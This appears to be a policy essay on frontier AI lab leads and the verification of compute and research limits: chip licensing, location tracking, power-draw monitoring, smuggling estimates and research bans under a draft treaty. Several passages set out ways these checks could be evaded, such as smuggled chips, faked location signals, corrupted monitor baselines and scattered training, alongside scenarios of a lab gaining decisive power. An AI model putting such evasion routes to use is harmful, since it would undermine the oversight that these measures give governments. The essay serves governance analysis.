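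Open models are also gaining on closed ones, according to Mozilla. The length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Followers could then do their own research with AI nearly as good as the leader's, so automating research would give the leader little advantage.

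Copying only helps rivals catch up if the leader releases its models, since a lab that kept an automated researcher to itself would give them much less to copy. Rivals took 130 days to match the first reasoning model. If the leader were moving at ten times the old pace, it would make as much progress in that time as used to take more than three and a half years.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest forecast, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will beat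 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a more sceptical AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

The difference between the two forecasts matters less for policy than its size suggests. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years would justify preparing for one, even if it did not justify the most expensive measures. The AI Futures Project's higher figure deserves some caution because the revision depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

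Neither forecast covers how large one lab's lead would be. Three labs could automate their research in the same month and go through an intelligence explosion together. This would be extremely dangerous for other reasons, but no single lab would become dominant. Even in a slower explosion, one lab might gain an overwhelming lead if its rivals ran short of chips or money.

### From capability to power

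A lab with much better AI than anyone else's is still a company with offices, employees and an electricity supply, so its government can seize it. The US government has already shown that it will take a lab's models off the market. Forethought expects a government to step in if a private project gets close to AGI, but warns that the government would then be setting up a public project in haste and without other countries. A government also has to notice in time to act. Once the AI obeyed only the chief executive, the executive might outwit or ignore the board, and nobody else in the company would be in a position to warn officials.

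Some of the best evidence that AI capability doesn't automatically become power comes from an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). It reports interviews with senior national security leaders about how AI might change relations between states. Many thought the decisive factor was adoption, meaning whether armed forces and other institutions could work AI into what they do. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

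Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a single day several times the text of every book ever written. So far this capacity has not changed the foundations of national power. They suggest that the models may not be good enough yet, or that people haven't learned to use them. Factories also took time to learn to use electricity. At first they simply replaced a central engine with an electric one, and they worked out better ways to organise production later.

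Their most worrying example concerns nuclear submarines, which deter an attack because enemies can't find them. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, while navies were still commissioning submarines designed for the old conditions. A country that could find every enemy submarine would have weakened one of the main obstacles to domination.

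But the example takes ten years. Somebody also has to manufacture the sensors, put them in the sea and build weapons that can use what they detect. A lab that is four months ahead and has no navy can't do this, and its rivals would probably have the same AI long before the work was finished. A government that took over the lab would have a better chance, because it already has ships and factories. To matter against a nuclear power, a lead would have to last through years of production, or the AI would have to shorten those years drastically with automated factories that nobody has built.

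Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need no factories and can happen within days. Rivals are also further behind in cyber capabilities than in most areas. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A lab that could break into its competitors' data centres might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by corrupting their training runs, without having to defeat any government. Defenders can use AI too, but defences based on an older model might not stop an attacker using a newer one.

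It is therefore easier to imagine a lab gaining a decisive lead over other labs than over a major state. For the lab to dominate states, its government would have to fail to act, or choose to help.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from repeating METR's measurement at every frontier lab with the same method. If OpenAI and Google turned out to have doubled their pace within a few weeks of Anthropic, the gaps between the labs would probably stay short. If the leader's pace rose to four times the old rate while its rivals stayed at double, the lead would be growing, regardless of the public scores. Comparing the labs' unreleased models in the same way would fix the largest omission in the present figures.

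Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, suggest tracking automation by estimating how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers, subtracting one to get the excess speed, and measuring how long that excess takes to double. The same calculation works for research as a whole. For research to go from 1.7 times its normal pace to ten times, the excess would have to grow from 0.7 to 9, which is almost four doublings. If the doublings came more and more slowly while the lab's stock of chips grew as usual, compute would probably be the limit. If they came faster, the compounding example would start to look realistic.

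Labs could test the bottleneck directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and AI labour and comparing what they achieve. This would cost very little compared with a frontier training run. Outsiders can keep measuring how long rivals take to match each new method, and how long AI-designed machines or drugs take to go from computer design to real-world use.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring all this is becoming more difficult. High scores can also overstate a model's abilities. Hong found that neither of the top two models on Epoch AI's index did Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of employees.

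Governments may also have little time to wait for an answer. METR's investigation took 11 weeks. In that time, a lab moving at ten times the old pace would make about two years' worth of progress.

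## Can AI hardware be licensed, located and monitored?

Governments may learn too late how far ahead a lab is, but they can find out much more easily how many chips it has, so most of the stronger proposals begin with hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. Large numbers of chips are also harder to hide than a better training method, which can be emailed abroad. A hundred thousand AI chips need a large building, a cooling system and so much electricity that inspectors can look for them in satellite images and power records.

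According to Astral Codex Ten, only a handful of companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can produce them. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

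Regulators could also leave nearly all other electronics alone, because only about 1 in 400,000 of the world's chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on linked ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could gather in secret.

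### A licence for each step

A full licensing system would track each chip from the factory to the models it trains. Chip factories would register with the government and admit inspectors, who would count the chips as they were made. Each chip would get a unique ID number. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must also register and accept inspections. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them than drug manufacturers and pharmacies.

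Every seller would then report each sale or export to a registry, and a buyer would need permission to resell. In 2024, Belfield thought a useful registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list would now miss several important hardware owners, and it never included the Chinese chipmakers.

Owners of large data centres would register them, protect them against theft and hacking, and report how they used them. An auditor could also send a small cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the test would not show what it was computing.

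A company planning a very large training run would at first only have to notify the government. Later it might need to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval, as people already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Before release, independent experts would test the model, and the regulator could demand more safeguards or refuse permission. To help prevent a decisive lead, the licence would also have to cover the company's internal use of the model.

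A company that broke the rules at any step could lose access to new chips.

American law is strongest on exports. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. The January 2026 rules allow some sales to China, but require chipmakers to identify their customers, check that those customers identify theirs, and have an independent laboratory test the chips. The government has much less control inside the country. In 2024, an order from President Biden required companies to report frontier training runs and large data centres, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Defense Production Act might let a president take control of the chip supply in an emergency, but no federal law requires a lab to get approval for a training run.

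### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning export controls into an international system called the Secure Chips Agreement. It would work alongside an International AI Agency, which would set safety and security standards and certify the countries that enforced them. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country without a certificate. A country that lost its certificate could regain access by fixing its rules.

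The proposed chip agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept international safeguards. It would need only a few founding members, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield expects these countries to join because they wouldn't want another country to attract AI companies with lax rules, the way tax havens attract money.

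The United States briefly had a weaker version of this policy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered to double a country's chip limit, to as many as 100,000 advanced chips, if its government aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, so it is unknown whether the offer would have changed any country's behaviour.

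Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. Restrictions encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that let others decide whether they could have advanced chips. China would probably see it as hostile. Belfield replies that export controls already cause these problems and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in.

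That is a reasonable case for the agreement as an improvement on export controls, but a much weaker one for using it to stop the leading lab, which is probably American. The other members would have to cut off the country that designs most of the chips, and several of them, including Taiwan, depend on that country for their defence. Effective inspections would also take time to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Belfield uses as a model, adopted its standard inspection agreement thirteen years after it was founded.

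### Finding the chips

Licensing new chips would not cover the millions that companies already own. To find those, a government could start by demanding full sales records from Nvidia and TSMC, then send inspectors to count the chips at each address. Epoch AI already works out roughly who owns the world's AI chips from company disclosures, earnings reports and analysts' estimates. Rodriguez and Cox say in a summary of Plan A that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that their owners could declare.

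Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should mainly follow chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Several small data centres can also do the work of a large one. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, but the owner has to let them in.

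Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers together can narrow down the region without learning the exact address. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but if someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place.

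Outside estimates of a country's AI computing power are imprecise, especially for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two. The first, the sum of chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and access to Western cloud services, is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, based on how much computing China's AI industry needed, is about 2.8 million. Their agreement is encouraging, but the second involved a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't enforce its current rules without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

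### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Export controls are the best available test of how well governments can track chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments still described smuggling as small and insignificant.

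In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik's *US Cybersecurity Firms Back a Bill to Stop AI Chip Smuggling* (2026, in Chinese), a Russian state outlet's summary of American reporting. In June the Commerce Department closed a loophole that could have let chips reach embargoed countries through third countries.

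The main proposal for doing better is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include it and two other chip security bills in the annual defence bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the act would let companies verify a chip's location through inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chip.

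The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia engineers and other representatives privately said the company could do it. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Three companies that support the bill develop location technology, so both sides have money at stake.

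Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections. Inspectors, Rehman argues, need to arrive at random or with very little notice, before anyone can move the evidence. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirements. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft doesn't explain what would happen if a user faked the signals.

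An even bigger limitation is that the requirements apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. They might keep American chips away from a covert Chinese project, but they would give regulators no information about a lab in California.

Legal sales may matter more than smuggling. The January 2026 rules let China buy up to half as many of each permitted chip as American customers have bought. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calculates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200 chips, 85% of them in the United States, so China could buy 850,000. Including a similar AMD chip would bring the total to nearly 900,000. Because an H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, these chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Reuters reports that Chinese buyers must show that their security procedures are sufficient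 and may not use the chips for military purposes (Shepardson, Alper and Freifeld). American officials would struggle to check either condition without regular access to the data centres.

### Sixteen chips

Regulators also have to decide how large a group of chips they can ignore. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s in their draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

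An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Real training runs waste much of that speed while chips wait for data. If the chips achieve 40% of it, 16 of them perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years. It would take two years at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but about twice as fast to process.

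Even at the slower speed, the chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. An unmonitored cluster could therefore complete about twenty runs of this size a year without the required approval. The chip limit protects the ban on large runs, but to enforce the approval rule with hardware controls alone, regulators would have to monitor much smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips.

### Checking what chips are doing

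Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to know what it is being used for, mainly whether it is training a model or running one for customers. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip running a model for customers sends out only short pieces of text.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The group can still run a model, but it can't efficiently join a larger training run. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the company's code.

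Inspectors could also use a device called a network tap to record what goes into and out of the servers, then rerun a random sample of the work on separate machines to see whether the results match. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of only 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling covers only recorded work, so inspectors would also have to make sure that no chips were being used for unrecorded work.

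The companies and governments being checked would not want to hand over their secrets. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that repeating the work would require a data centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". A 2026 design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, is meant to work without any digital part that both sides trust. It relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks, physical monitoring and simple analogue components that both sides can inspect.

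Monitoring a chip's power supply might be simpler. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours as it sat idle, trained models and ran them. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which the operator mixed training with declared work, usually within about three seconds. Scher and Thiergart had expected this kind of detection to be difficult, so the result is an advance.

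The monitor may not work as well in a large data centre. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour, and they would need a way to combine the readings. Kimpson also found that the monitor could miss training entirely if the recording of permitted work was corrupt. A government that controlled the building might be able to corrupt the recording, so inspectors would have to supervise it when it was first made.

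Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, or control which other chips it could communicate with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

| Tool | What it can show | Readiness |
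|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are at a site and whether any leave | Usable now |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia reportedly considers them feasible |
| Limits on connections | That a group of chips can't easily join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Power readings | Whether a chip is training a model | Successful laboratory experiment |
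| Repeating a sample of work | Whether the owner's records are accurate | Pilot under construction |
| Tamper-resistant processors | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Needs development |

The hardware company Amodo runs the pilot. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo is building the system on a single rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification tools on H100 servers with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both its failures and its successes.

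None of this is ready for a treaty. In a 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), a non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make a treaty much cheaper and might make governments more willing to sign it.

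Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against focusing on tools that show only that chips are running permitted models. Those tools would support a complete pause on training. Rules that allowed some training, such as Plan A's rising ceiling, would require inspectors to check the training itself, which is harder. Without tools for that, governments may have to choose between a complete pause and no limit.

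### How accurate the accounts must be

A data centre's operator could prove that it had obeyed a limit on AI research by accounting for nearly all its chips' working hours. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any such limit, short of switching off the chips, needs this accounting. Even a rule that delays the internal use of a new model is easy to break on chips that nobody monitors.

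In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job and the chip-hours it used, and that auditors check the logs. They think strong audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That might be good enough to stop a company from using two-thirds of its chips to improve AI when it had promised to use only a fifth. It would be much less useful for Lifland and colleagues' stricter proposal, which leaves at most 5% of a lab's compute for that work. If the 6% refers to all of a company's chips, the error would be larger than the whole allowance.

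The draft treaty would require far better accounts of chip use. At 40% utilisation, about 80 H100s can complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in a year. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99.9% of a year's chip-hours to rule out one such run. If 6% went unexplained and the owner could use those chips together, a forbidden run would take about five days. Limiting the connections between chips would help a lot, because it would stop the owner from combining small amounts of unexplained time.

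### A covert project with half a million chips

Plan A estimates that if chip companies and inspectors cooperated, governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips when the deal began. Nobody has yet traced close to that share. The remaining 1.5% is the share of one country's chips that its government might hide, not a share of the world's chips or the probability that a covert project exists.

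The scenario assumes that a covert project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that would exist worldwide at the start of 2029. The two figures are compatible if the country hiding the chips had about 33 million in all.

Plan A's forecasters calculate that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive lead. Their main reason is that compute drives progress. About half of the world's chips would be used for AI research, so the declared projects would together have some 200 times as many research chips as the covert one. The covert project would also struggle to get new chips, since inspectors would watch the factories. And because declared labs would improve mainly by using more chips, the covert project could copy only part of their progress.

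The result depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. The formula for research speed used earlier to estimate compute bottlenecks gives a rough idea. Suppose the covert project had 1/200 of the chips but as much research labour as everyone else. Work that took the declared projects one year would then take it:

- about 3.5 years if labour replaced compute easily (r = 0.5);
- about 14 years in the middle case (r = 0);
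- about 47 years if labour replaced compute poorly (r = −0.4).

Equal labour is a generous assumption, because AI researchers also need chips to run on. However, stolen or published methods would speed the project up. It could plausibly take more than a decade, but a decade is not a safe minimum.

Half a million H100-equivalents is also a lot of hardware by today's standards, only slightly less than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, it could complete one of today's largest training runs in about six days. A covert project of this size would be slow compared with the rest of the world in 2029, but it could still be dangerous if a few hundred thousand good chips were enough for a lab to fully automate its research.

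Half a million H100s would also be hard to conceal in one place. At up to 700 watts each, they could draw 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is over a third of the 960 megawatts planned for a nuclear-powered Amazon campus, which Belfield gives as an example of a detectable site. A government could reduce the power needed at one site by using newer chips, which do more work per watt, or by dividing the chips between several buildings, but each extra building would need staff and supplies that might attract attention.

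Smuggled chips are the best reason to doubt the 98.5% figure. Inspectors following Nvidia's records would lose track of a chip once a smuggler had it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that more chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025 than Plan A's entire covert project would use. Those chips will make up a small share of China's total by 2029 if its legal stock grows quickly. A Chinese government that wanted a deal could help find them, but if it planned to cheat, it would have a supply that no American company could trace.

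The estimate also does not apply under a complete ban, because other developers would no longer be advancing. A covert project with the same half a million chips might then have the world's best AI much sooner.

### What weakens hardware control

Controlling hardware works as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year. At that rate, the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from $500,000 to about $84,000 in five years. Many more people could afford them, and inspectors would have to look in many more places.

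Better methods are a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, regulators would have to cut the limit from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and one after two and a half years to keep the same level of protection. Restrictions on research would slow the improvement in methods.

Training across many sites would make chips harder to find. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they lost no time sending data to each other. In practice, slow connections leave the chips idle for much of the time. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips. If frontier scale means 10^26 FLOP, that is still about 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which the treaty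 would require approval.

Labs operating legally have little reason to spread training across several sites, because a single large data centre is more efficient. Scher and Thiergart warn that a ban would change this, since anyone evading it would want to avoid large sites. They think several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might be able to carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Belfield also accepts that progress in distributed training would weaken the case for his proposed agreement.

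Limits on training also don't cover what a developer can do with a model afterwards. Reasoning models often give better answers when given more computing power, and a lab can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Neither adds to the FLOP count of the training run. To control this, inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. That could work for a lab's private model, but not for one whose weights are already public.

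Monitoring would be harder still once AI left the data centre, partly because armies are unlikely to let rivals examine the software in their drones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify many agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

Even perfect hardware monitoring would not stop a lab from using a permitted model to design better training methods. The model's written answers would fit easily through the limited connections meant to prevent training.

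## Can AI research be monitored, including research on its edges?

Limits on hardware leave a gap because better methods get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year, and they think inspectors should not monitor home computers even if they could. But at that rate of improvement, inspectors would eventually have to monitor them, and they might be unable to.

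The gap could open much faster. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, has published an estimate that the compute needed to catch up with existing models may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold margin between the treaty's limit and today's largest training runs would disappear in under 14 months instead of a little over four years. A different approach to AI, perhaps one that copies the brain more closely, might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly matter.

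*Is a pause enforceable* raises the possibility that every policy has a "breakdown point", a size below which training runs are too small to police. As methods improve, the training runs needed to build dangerous AI get smaller and closer to that point.

### Controlled and banned research

The draft treaty restricts research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training outside monitored data centres, better AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. A Research Controls division would classify this work as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research would be illegal, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Each country would set its own penalties and create a secure place for researchers to report accidental discoveries.

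The treaty would exempt research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, unless it advanced general abilities. But nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. The transformer came from a 2017 paper on machine translation. Byte-pair encoding, a method many language models use to break text into pieces, came from another translation paper a year earlier. A regulator applying the draft treaty would probably have allowed both projects as work on an application.

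In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that harmless AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity. The draft lets the division change its definitions and answer researchers' questions about them, which should help. A researcher who asked first and got permission would also have less reason to hide a surprising result.

The boundary is especially awkward for tangential research, because most people who do it have other purposes. The treaty leaves the details open, but a regulator could reasonably draw the lines like this:

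| Field | Leave alone | Allow with monitoring | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chips that are poor at running or training AI | Tamper-resistant chips for inspectors | Faster or more efficient AI chips |
| Training across distant sites | Small medical models trained at several hospitals | Ways of detecting scattered training | Methods for training large general models at scattered sites |
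| Optimisation mathematics | Theorems, and algorithms for uses such as scheduling | Tests on medium-sized language models | New methods that make large general models much cheaper to train |

Chip design is the easiest of these to police. A designer needs software from one of a few companies, such as Synopsys or Cadence, and technical specifications from the factory that will make the chip. Scher suggests that the software companies and the factory could refuse to serve forbidden projects, and experts could take finished chips apart to check their performance. Chips with two uses are harder to regulate. A better graphics chip for games might also train AI well, so the regulator would have to limit what a chip can do, regardless of its stated purpose. The main hardware companies employ about 900,000 people, so monitoring the companies is far cheaper than monitoring their staff.

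Training across distant sites is harder to restrict. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own hardware. It reports that new methods have cut the communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. These methods weaken any rule that assumes frontier training needs a large, visible cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines this problem.

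Ordinary companies also want these methods to link their own data centres, and hospitals use related ones to train a shared model without sharing patients' records. A limit on the size of the model would let the hospitals continue. But developers have already published several of the methods, so a ban could only prevent further improvements. Inspectors would also have to do some of this research themselves to know what to look for, much as the 1946 plan for an atomic authority would have required the authority to study explosives.

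A regulator should leave most optimisation mathematics alone. Training a model is an optimisation problem, since it means adjusting the model's weights step by step to reduce its errors, but so is scheduling an airline's flights. A mathematician working on a theorem needs no chips and leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. The risk of leaving this work alone also looks bearable. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the choice of optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, the better one saved less than half the compute, equivalent to under eight months of progress at the threefold rate. A future optimiser might save more, but the regulator could still step in when somebody tried it on a large model.

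### How much hardware does research need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training. For each one, Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, added up the computation used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware.

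This is the source of Scher's figure that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. A limit equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half of them. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 at its rated 16-bit speed could repeat them in about 11 hours.

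A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check that the answer is the same without training a whole model. These innovations may still need many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically. Such limits might slow it more in future, because the computation behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need almost no computation, 10^24 FLOP. These figures omit failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that labs keep secret, so the research used more compute than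 they show. But researchers short of chips would presumably waste fewer of them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much individual improvements in AI methods reduce the compute needed for training. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain.

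They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

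A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes produced a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. That is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. It also leaves out reasoning models and recent advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

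These results are compatible with Barnett's, because Barnett measured the compute needed to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how valuable a method is when used at scale. The transformer took little compute to invent and was enormously valuable in large training runs. A covert team with eight chips could invent something similar, but the method's advantage might look modest in small tests, and the team would need far more hardware to get the full benefit. Limits on compute would therefore make the best ideas harder to recognise and to use.

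That is encouraging for inspectors, but the runs described as "large" in this research are small by today's standards. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is barely above the level at which the treaty would require approval. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would finish it in about 24 days at 40% utilisation. A hidden team with that much hardware could have discovered how good the transformer was. The team would still need a big data centre to build a frontier model, so the best time to catch a forbidden method is when somebody tries to use it in a training run on that scale.

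### Whom to watch

Monitoring research is conceivable because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter.

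A ban would also persuade most researchers to do something else, because they would risk prison and disgrace and investors would stop funding the work. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, a 90% cut in effort would make the treaty's hundredfold margin last about 42 years instead of four. Progress would probably fall less than that, because researchers at rival labs duplicate each other's work and those who carried on would be the most determined. AI could also replace many of those who left.

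Scher's catalogue sorts 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban into four groups: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add similar rewards to its offer of asylum. Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious hiring and chip rentals. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed this kind of monitoring by satellites and other technical means, and forbidden countries to obstruct it.

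Inspectors could also interview researchers and search buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to question staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection that the host can't refuse, though none ever has. The AI treaty's challenge inspections are weaker because either the United States or China could block them. The other four mechanisms are intelligence work to find unknown projects, public orders from leaders to obey the ban, sting operations and lie detectors. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

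Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a large covert project than a small one. If each member independently had a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 200 people would have about a 98% chance of being exposed within the year, while a team of five would have about a 10% chance. The small teams that are possible according to Barnett's figures are therefore the least likely to contain an informer.

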